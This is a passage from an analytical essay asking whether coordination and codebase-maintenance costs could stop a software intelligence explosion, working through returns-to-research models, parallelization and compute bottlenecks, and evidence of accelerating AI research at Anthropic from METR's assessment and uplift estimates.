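where *a* is a constant. The parallelization exponent, λ, plays the same role as the earlier scaling exponent *b*, setting how much extra researchers raise the pace. The other exponent, β, measures how much harder improvements become. At β = 0.5, each doubling of software divides the pace by 1.41 unless research effort grows.

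While humans do the research, a company has to keep hiring just to maintain its pace. After full automation with a fixed stock of chips, better software supplies the researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *S*. Putting *S* in place of *E* shows how the pace changes:

growth rate of S ∝ S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. In the earlier example of a company that automates its research, λ was 0.5 in every row. Progress accelerated in the row where β was 0.26 and *r* was 1.9, and slowed down in the row where β was 0.68 and *r* was 0.74.

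Chan and colleagues point out that *E* is exactly proportional to *S* only when better software makes AI cheaper to run. If it makes AI more capable instead, the equation also requires the assumption that a gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

The losses found in software engineering enter this equation in three places:

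- *Losses that worsen as the workforce grows*, such as duplicated work and waiting for colleagues, lower λ.
- *Losses that take the same share of time at any size* lower the constant *a*. If every researcher spends a fifth of each day on paperwork, all progress is slower, but *r* does not change.
- *Work that grows with the codebase*, such as maintenance, raises β if the code grows as the software improves.

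Only the first and third can turn acceleration into slowdown.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing λ or β. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the benefit of extra researchers must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of the work:

λ × growth rate of E = β × growth rate of S

So *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated that AI work per unit of computing grew about 2.5-fold a year on tasks of fixed difficulty, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

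Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated *r* in three fields of AI research, using publication records to measure research effort. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It raised this to 4, because better software also makes models more capable and because developers improve them after the initial training. It then lowered the figure to 1.2, because chips and experiment compute would stop growing and the easiest discoveries would already have been made.

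The table compares these estimates with one for computer chess that Tadepalli cites. The last column shows how far λ would have to fall, with β unchanged, to bring the central estimate down to 1.

| Estimate | Central *r* | Range | Fall in λ that brings *r* to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 | 47% |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.3 | 0.73–2.09 | 21% |
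| Reinforcement learning (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 | 17% |
| AI software after adjustments (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 17% |
| Efficiency of running AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 7% |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Already below 1 |

Ho and Whitfill distrust their own figures, partly because measuring research effort by papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a component of today's language models that computer vision researchers developed first. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed that the rate was constant. When they measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of publications, the growth rates they used imply an *r* just below 1.

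The separate exponents look wrong too. Chan and colleagues report that, averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe of a whole field. Ho and Whitfill hope the ratio is more reliable than the separate exponents.

The growth of computing power may have inflated *r* as well. Some improvements help far more in large training runs than in small ones, so researchers kept gaining from them as companies bought more chips. In an analysis Tadepalli cites, training efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Such improvements account for a factor of 2,700, and the rest account for a factor of only 2.6. However, most estimates of *r* omit the improvements that developers make after the initial training, and including them would raise *r*.

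### What r already contains

These estimates already include the coordination losses of human teams, or at least the losses that grew with the fields, so the sceptic needs evidence of an additional penalty. On Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, λ would have to be 17% to 47% lower for AI researchers than for the human researchers in the data to stop acceleration. If the penalty came from maintenance instead, β would have to be 20% to 90% higher. That could happen if agents add much more code for each improvement than people did, or write code that is harder to extend.

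Smaller penalties can still cause long delays. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, AI progress would reach ten times its present pace about 17 months after full automation. They start from the recent pace, at which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, and assume that no other bottleneck appears. Repeating the calculation with lower values of λ gives:

| λ compared with the historical value | *r* | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
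|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.39 | 17 months |
| 10% lower | 1.25 | 25 months |
| 20% lower | 1.11 | 55 months |
| 30% lower | 0.97 | Never |

Crossing the threshold, as in the last row, makes little difference at first but much more after many doublings. With *r* at 0.97, each doubling takes only 2% longer than the one before. After ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, a doubling takes 5.5 months instead of 4.5.

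It is uncertain whether AI researchers would suffer a penalty this large. If the human λ were 0.76, the exponent implied by the decline in commits per active developer, λ for AI researchers would have to fall to between 0.40 and 0.63 to stop acceleration. The agents that copied pandoc had an exponent of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which is within or below that range. But that exponent comes from one team working on one program, while λ describes a whole workforce, which can spread over many problems. Such exponents also depend heavily on the method used to estimate them, as the other open-source estimate of 4/3 shows.

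Some losses may also be smaller for AI. As a field expands, its recruits may be less able on average than the people already there, which would lower the human λ. Copies of a model are all equally able, so adding them would not cause this loss.

### The parallelization ceiling

Trammell's more fundamental objection is that the standard model lets any amount of research happen at once. At λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. The time for a doubling would fall from nine months to less than two hours, which is too short for many of the experiments it would depend on. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

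Trammell therefore adds a parallelization ceiling, the most research effort that people or AI can use productively at one time with present tools. If a company has more researchers than this, the surplus contributes nothing. Better tools raise the ceiling. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and a good system for coordinating agents similarly lets more AI research proceed at once.

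This objection does not count human coordination losses twice. Trammell thinks research has usually had fewer researchers than it could use, so the ceiling would have had little effect on the historical data. It could start to matter when automation suddenly multiplies the workforce.

What happens next depends on how fast the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. They are easier to compare with the standard model if each doubling of software raises the ceiling by a fixed factor. The last two columns use that simplification, with the ceiling already limiting research:

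| How fast the ceiling rises | Result | Rise per software doubling if *r* = 1.2 | If *r* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research effort | Same acceleration as in the standard model | × 2 or more | × 2 or more |
| More slowly than that, but faster than technology itself advances | Slower acceleration | × 1.78 to 2 | × 1.44 to 2 |
| Just fast enough for steady growth | A faster pace that does not keep rising | × 1.78 | × 1.44 |

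If the ceiling rose even more slowly, progress would gradually slow. So for acceleration to continue, each doubling of software efficiency would have to let a company productively use at least 44% to 78% more research effort. The tests in which newer models merged far more of one another's changes suggest that the ceiling has been rising, but nobody has measured how fast it rises relative to software efficiency.

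Automation could also cause a large, one-time rise in the ceiling, because copies of a model may be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell expects this rise but notes that a workforce that keeps growing could eventually reach the new ceiling too.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) weakens the assumption in a different way, which it credits to Trammell. It assumes that a growing population of AI researchers takes on the work that is easiest to divide first, so λ falls as the population grows. Multiplying research effort by ten million then raises the growth of technology across the whole economy from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, a factor of 13. With λ fixed at 0.75, the value the paper uses elsewhere, the factor would be about 180,000. The two versions can give very different results for a millionfold increase in research effort even when their results for modest increases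 are similar.

Trammell proposes measuring the effect by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The results would show at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Keeping the period and starting point the same helps separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem.

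The experimenters would have to decide how to supply GPUs. If each agent comes with its own, the experiment measures how well agents divide the work. If every group gets the same number regardless of its size, a large group may stall because its agents are waiting for GPUs, and the result is weak evidence about coordination. The experiments with up to 1,024 agents ran for a fixed period but had the agents copy existing programs, and the NanoGPT runs described earlier compared models, not team sizes.

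### Experiment compute

Problems other than coordination could also hold back a large AI workforce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers shortages of human labour, data, and the computing power needed to run experiments, run AI researchers and train new models. Experiments are a particular concern because full automation adds researchers but not the chips to test their ideas.

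How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and experiment compute. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can replace experiments, for instance because researchers predict results or choose more informative tests. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit however many researchers a company runs. If the two inputs start out equally important, unlimited researchers could raise research effort at most 2-fold at σ = 0.5, 16-fold at σ = 0.8 and 512-fold at σ = 0.9. Research effort could therefore still grow a great deal at σ = 0.9 before reaching the limit.

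Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies for an explosion with fixed chips. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

| Elasticity | Condition for sustained acceleration |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | *r* above 1, as in the standard model |
| σ equal to 1 | *r* multiplied by labour's share of research input must be above 1 |
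| σ below 1 | β must be negative, so that discoveries get easier over time |

The last condition is very demanding, because if discoveries got easier, even a constant number of humans would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute. This method gave a σ of 2.58.

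The second estimate accounted for the growth of frontier models. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the latest one, each experiment becomes more expensive as models grow, even while the price of computing falls. Counting experiments of that size instead of raw computing gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

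The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption also fixes the number of frontier-size experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The regression behind that estimate also controls for training compute, so only differences in staff numbers are left for it to explain. With a different calculation of computing prices, the first estimate fell to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but not significantly different from it.

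It may be more useful to ask how well small experiments predict large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and that further research might improve their methods. More efficient algorithms do not by themselves narrow the relative gap in size between experiments and the frontier model, because they let a company enlarge both by the same factor on the same chips.

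Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that there is no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other. That dependence may also change over time. In an online discussion, Whitfill suggested that σ could fall, in which case an explosion would begin and then fizzle out.

Even the middle case, σ = 1, can stop acceleration. Ho and Whitfill put computing's share of research input at about two-thirds, leaving a third for labour. Their estimates of *r* would then fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Forethought cut its estimate by much less, from 4 to 3, reasoning that companies have not been able to run more and more frontier-size experiments in the past either, because training runs grew along with the supply of chips. This disagreement affects *r* more than the 17% to 47% penalty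 that the argument from software engineering requires.

### Tasks left to humans

Before full automation, people still do part of the research, and their part can limit the whole. Tadepalli proves that if AI can do a share *a* of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research capacity above

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

where *L* is the capacity of the human researchers without AI. Here σ measures how easily extra work on one research task makes up for less work on another.

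Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks. At σ = 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. Human researchers can all move to the remaining 10% and do ten times as much of it, so research capacity can rise at most tenfold. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists apply to programs that only partly benefit from more processors. At σ = 0.5, doing far more of the automated tasks can partly make up for the shortage of human work, and research capacity can rise at most 100-fold.

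| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit at σ = 0 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.61 (Tadepalli's central value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 2 | × 4 | × 6 |
| 90% | × 10 | × 100 | × 370 |
| 99% | × 100 | × 10,000 | × 130,000 |

These are limits on capacity, and the pace rises by less than capacity does when λ is below 1. If changing large shared systems were among the last tasks AI learned to do, software engineering would set the limit until full automation removed it.

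Tadepalli's model has no moment of full automation, but progress can still accelerate if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This requires two versions of *r* to be above 1, one for the efficiency of AI researchers and one for the range of tasks they can do. The central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency, as given earlier, and 3.45 for the range of tasks, based on the growing length of the tasks that METR finds AI can complete. A value of 3.45 means that each doubling of cumulative research raises the limit set by human tasks about elevenfold.

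Both figures contain λ. An extra coordination penalty of about 7% would stop acceleration through the first condition, whereas the second would hold up to a penalty of about 70%. In Tadepalli's simulations, 49% of draws satisfied both conditions. Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are uncertain and the model leaves out experiment compute. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurred, more than all the other inputs combined.

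### Forethought's simulations

The models so far mostly ask whether progress accelerates. Forethought also simulated how far it would go. In its scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and the stock of chips stays fixed. The simulation draws four inputs at random from wide ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
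| Initial speed-up of software progress | × 2 | × 8 | × 32 |
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible progress before software reaches its limits, in years at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent for parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input is λ (middle value 0.6) multiplied by labour's share of research input (middle value 0.5). Forethought set *r* to fall steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the limit. At the middle values, progress therefore accelerates for the first sixth of the doublings to the limit and then slows down.

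In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress did. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so three years of overall progress here means six years of software progress.

The initial speed-up has the simplest effect, since doubling it makes everything happen twice as fast. Very large gains also require a high *r* and a distant limit. Adding the time needed to train new models hardly changed the results. Forethought assumed the company would use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Under that assumption, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one was just under 20%.

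Coordination losses reduce only the part of the initial speed-up that comes from having more researchers. Forethought's simple formula gives a factor of 30^0.3 = 2.8 for the larger number of researchers and 30^0.5 = 5.5 for their greater speed, which multiply to about 15. With no coordination losses, the first factor would also be 5.5 and the total would be 30, so the assumed losses halve the initial speed-up.

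An extra penalty would also lower *r*. The table starts from Forethought's middle values, reduces λ by the same 17% and 47% as before, and leaves out the limit on software:

| λ | *r* | Initial speed-up | Time for three years' worth of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (Forethought's value) | 1.2 | × 8 | 6 months |
| 0.50 (17% lower) | 1.0 | × 6.7 | 11 months |
| 0.32 (47% lower) | 0.63 | × 4.9 | 33 months |

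In the second row, progress stops accelerating after the initial jump, but three years' worth of progress still happens in one year. In the third row, the jump fades, and progress averages roughly its recent overall pace, even without new chips.

Forethought describes the exponent for parallel labour, λ, as less important than the other inputs, but this is partly because its simulations drew *r* and λ independently, so a low λ never lowered *r*. Independent draws make sense when the uncertainty is about λ's past value, since any estimate has to fit the same historical data. But the sceptic is asking what happens if AI researchers coordinate worse than the humans in those data did. In that case λ would fall while β stayed the same, lowering *r*, and the simulations would understate the effect.

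### The effect of a penalty in each model

A coordination penalty beyond the one already in the historical data has different effects depending on what else limits research:

| Model | Effect of the extra penalty |
|---|---|
| Standard model | Slower acceleration, or none if λ falls by more than 17% to 47% |
| Trammell's model, ceiling rising as fast as research effort | Same as the standard model |
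| Trammell's model, ceiling rising more slowly | Slower acceleration, or a faster pace that does not keep rising |
| Experiment compute hard to replace (σ below 1) | A delay in reaching the limit set by compute, which itself stays the same |
| Some tasks left to humans | A slower approach to the human limit, and a slower rise in that limit as AI learns more tasks |
| Forethought's simulations | A smaller initial jump, followed by slower acceleration or an earlier slowdown |

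A coordination penalty does not impose a hard ceiling on progress in any of these models. The only hard ceiling in them is Forethought's limit on how efficient software can become, and a penalty would delay reaching that limit.

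## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

AI companies have automated enough of their research that their records can be used to test part of the sceptical argument. If extra code and extra agents did as much harm as good, a company using far more of both would write more code without improving its models any faster. Anthropic is the best case because it has published figures on its code and let METR study its rate of progress from the inside.

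### Code and supervision at Anthropic

From 2021 to 2024, the amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed level, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which appeared in June 2026. Output began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, while engineers directed and reviewed the work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives the recent quarterly figures:

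| Period | Code merged per contributor (2021–2024 rate = 1) |
|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5 |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8 |
| April to June 2026 | 8.0 |

These add up to 16.3 quarters of output at the old rate, so the average contributor merged about as much code in nine months as in the four years from 2021 to 2024.

The share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, but this increase is hard to convert into a gain in speed. If AI took over 26% of the work and people did the rest at their old pace, the company would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller if people spend much of the saved time specifying and checking what AI does.

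Lines of code overstate progress for several reasons. Agents often use more lines than people do for the same function. Anthropic also sells software, and code for a product can raise the count without improving the next model. Finally, agents make it worthwhile to do jobs that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but the company is unlikely to have paid someone to do that. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

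### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out what eightfold code implies about researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's output. The simplest version of the calculation is

uplift = M^s

where *M* is the growth in code output and *s* is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* at 8 and *s* at one half, uplift is √8, or about 2.83. The calculation assumes that AI speeds up nothing except coding.

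Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The same growth in code would imply an uplift of 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between coding and other research work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. This assumption hardly affects the answer. The first four columns below give Kwa's results for three values of σ. The last column repeats the calculation for a hundredfold increase in code.

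| σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Uplift if code grows 8-fold | Uplift if code grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.8 |
| 1 | × 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 10 |
| 2 | × 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 26 |

The uplift stays near 2.8 because researchers can reallocate their time. At σ = 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend the time they save on coding on that other work. Coding falls to 17% of the day, leaving 1.66 times as many hours for everything else. With so little time spent coding, total code can grow eightfold only if each hour of coding produces 23 times as much.

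At σ = 2, code can replace much of the other work, so they spend 83% of the day coding. Each hour of coding then needs to produce only 4.8 times as much code to reach the same total. They do only a third as much other work as before, but the additional code makes up for the loss.

The near-perfect cancellation is a coincidence. Kwa shows that a small change in σ has no effect on the estimate when code grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is close to 8. If code grew a hundredfold, the same three values of σ would give very different estimates.

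The eightfold figure also sets a rough lower limit on σ. If research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions (σ = 0), code output could at most double, because researchers were spending half their time on the other work. Kwa finds it implausible that coding became more than 23 times as fast or that its share of researchers' time fell below 17%, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

All of this assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. They may write more code because directing agents is fun, or because they misjudge how much it helps, as the developers in METR's first trial did. In that case, the growth in code would be weaker evidence of the code's value.

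### Wordy code and barely useful code

The uplift is smaller if much of the extra code is padding. In METR's first trial, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.22 to 2.57, and the models were much older. If the same factor applied at Anthropic, useful code would have grown 4.4-fold, not eightfold.

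AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or to redo the entire statistical analysis for a single check. The table shows how such adjustments change the estimate, and its last row is an invented example.

| Assumption | Growth in useful code | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|
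| All code counts equally | 8-fold | 2.8 |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more | 8-fold, of uneven value | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4-fold | 2.1 |
| Both of these adjustments | 4.4-fold, of uneven value | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains is worthless | 2.7-fold | 1.6 |

Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the recent growth. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models did not seem much wordier. But he acknowledges that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it. His central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. If AI also made the non-coding half of the work 1.3 times as fast, an uplift of 2.83 would become 3.2.

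Experiments with a fixed task avoid counting code that nobody needed. In the pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone worked with AI, so the speed-up measures the benefit of a better model. The task also had a clear score and a single script to improve, so it involved little of the coordination that a large shared codebase requires.

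### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Progress in the models is a better test of acceleration than code output. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this progress with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

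METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
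| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR said the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR also warned that the earlier rate might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and that Anthropic's models are reaching the top of many of its benchmarks.

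Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a different explanation, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace never changed. Adding the recent internal models makes that explanation hard to defend, and raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

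METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled, an 80% share means that AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it might soon do so.

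*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most relevant finding for the sceptical argument. If upkeep or coordination were about to absorb most of Anthropic's gains, METR's staff would have had a good chance of noticing. But readers can't check the finding, because Anthropic redacted the details. It also removed important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts, which together made up most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster.

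Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, but used free tokens and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate of acceleration just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. With uncertainty this large, there is no practical difference between "just below 2" and "about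 2".

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling the speed of researchers, because they are only one of the inputs. Greenblatt had proposed a simple formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

He attributes about two-thirds of overall AI progress to software and one-third to larger training runs. If researchers become four times as fast at everything while experiment compute stays on its old trend, software progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. The contribution of larger training runs does not change, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75.

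By the same arithmetic, overall progress doubles only when software progress is 2.5 times as fast. The uplift needed for this depends heavily on the exponent for labour. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the required uplift with and without a matching increase in experiment compute.

| Exponent for labour | Uplift needed, experiment compute on its old trend | Uplift needed, experiment compute raised by the same factor |
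|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

Cotra reached a higher figure after reading METR's assessment, which she did not work on. She estimated that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, then widened the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. She gave labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the required uplift is the square of those numbers, or 4 to 9.

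Cotra then allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that total research effort had to double every year to maintain the old pace. After six months at twice that pace, researchers have made a year's worth of ordinary progress, and the next improvements are twice as hard to find. The old trend would have multiplied effort by only 1.41 in those six months. Maintaining the new pace therefore requires another 1.41 times as much effort, on top of the increase that produced the speed-up. With this adjustment, Cotra suggested that the uplift at Anthropic might be around 10, and stressed that it could be substantially higher or lower.

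Her estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12, but self-reports are weak evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Greenblatt guessed 1.55, with low confidence, and thought well-informed staff would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

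All of these figures describe how much faster researchers work. Speeding up researchers by a given factor is worth much more than increasing their number by the same factor. Cotra infers her figure from the acceleration itself, so it is not independent evidence that faster researchers caused the acceleration.

### How much of the gain came from experiment compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. He starts from Greenblatt's formula. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, which makes each additional experiment chip more valuable. If the company can buy compute at a constant price, it should therefore increase experiment compute by the same factor as researcher uplift.

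With an uplift of 4, labour then raises software progress by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.14, and compute raises it by 4^0.45, or 1.87. Together they raise it fourfold, with labour accounting for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to experiment compute, and leaves 20% unexplained. These percentages come from Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

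METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because experiments use compute too. Some of the staff METR interviewed described testing many more ideas at once, which fits Tadepalli's account. One said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked.

The main reply is that each additional chip may cost more than the last, because a company that wants more chips for experiments must buy them in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. If so, Anthropic would have increased experiment compute by less than the uplift, and AI would account for more of the acceleration.

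Tadepalli accepts that the cost of an additional chip probably rises, but doubts that it rises fast enough. For AI to account for 80% of the joint effect of AI and compute, that cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the company doubled its experiment compute. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

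Another possible reply is that Anthropic was slow to move chips between uses. For this to hold, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that very unlikely because the company presumably reviews its compute use constantly.

The argument lacks a figure for how much experiment compute grew. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But this bill also covers training and serving customers. The growth in spending also began before the acceleration, whereas Tadepalli's explanation requires experiment compute to have grown *faster* than before. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes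 that companies publish how they allocate compute. A record of those allocations going back to 2024 could largely resolve the dispute.

Part of the disagreement is about which gains to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made it worth buying, METR could reasonably count the whole gain as an effect of AI when estimating what would have happened without AI. But a software intelligence explosion by definition happens with a fixed stock of chips, so the part of the gain that depended on extra chips would be unavailable.

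Extra experiment compute would also bring the estimates of uplift closer together. If Anthropic increased this compute in step with researcher speed, an uplift of 2.5 would be enough to double overall progress at first, as the last column of the previous table shows. Kwa's central estimate from code alone is also 2.5. The match may be a coincidence, since Kwa's figure describes the second quarter of 2026 and METR's assessment covers the year to October, but Anthropic's figures can be explained without a tenfold uplift.

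### What this means for the sceptical argument

In less than a year, Anthropic's code output rose severalfold, even with a generous discount for verbose code, and its models improved faster. The burden of writing and maintaining so much software therefore did not cancel the benefits at this scale. The acceleration could have come from extra experiment compute or something unrelated to AI, but even then, the additional code did not slow the company enough to prevent faster progress.

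Reports from inside the company fit this conclusion. One researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. Claude also reviews every proposed change before it can be merged. In a test on past changes, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website. These are Anthropic's judgements of its own code, and they concern individual changes more than the state of the whole codebase.

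It is tempting to treat the gap between eightfold code and doubled progress as a measure of coordination costs. But the formulas of Kwa and Greenblatt predict a gap of this kind with no coordination costs at all:

| Step | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor | 8-fold |
| Researcher uplift, if half of research time was coding | 2.8-fold |
| Software progress, with experiment compute on its old trend | 1.8-fold |
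| Overall progress, with a third of it coming from larger training runs | 1.5-fold |

The increase shrinks because researchers also do other work, need compute for their experiments and produce only part of overall progress. None of these reductions depends on the size of the codebase or the number of agents.

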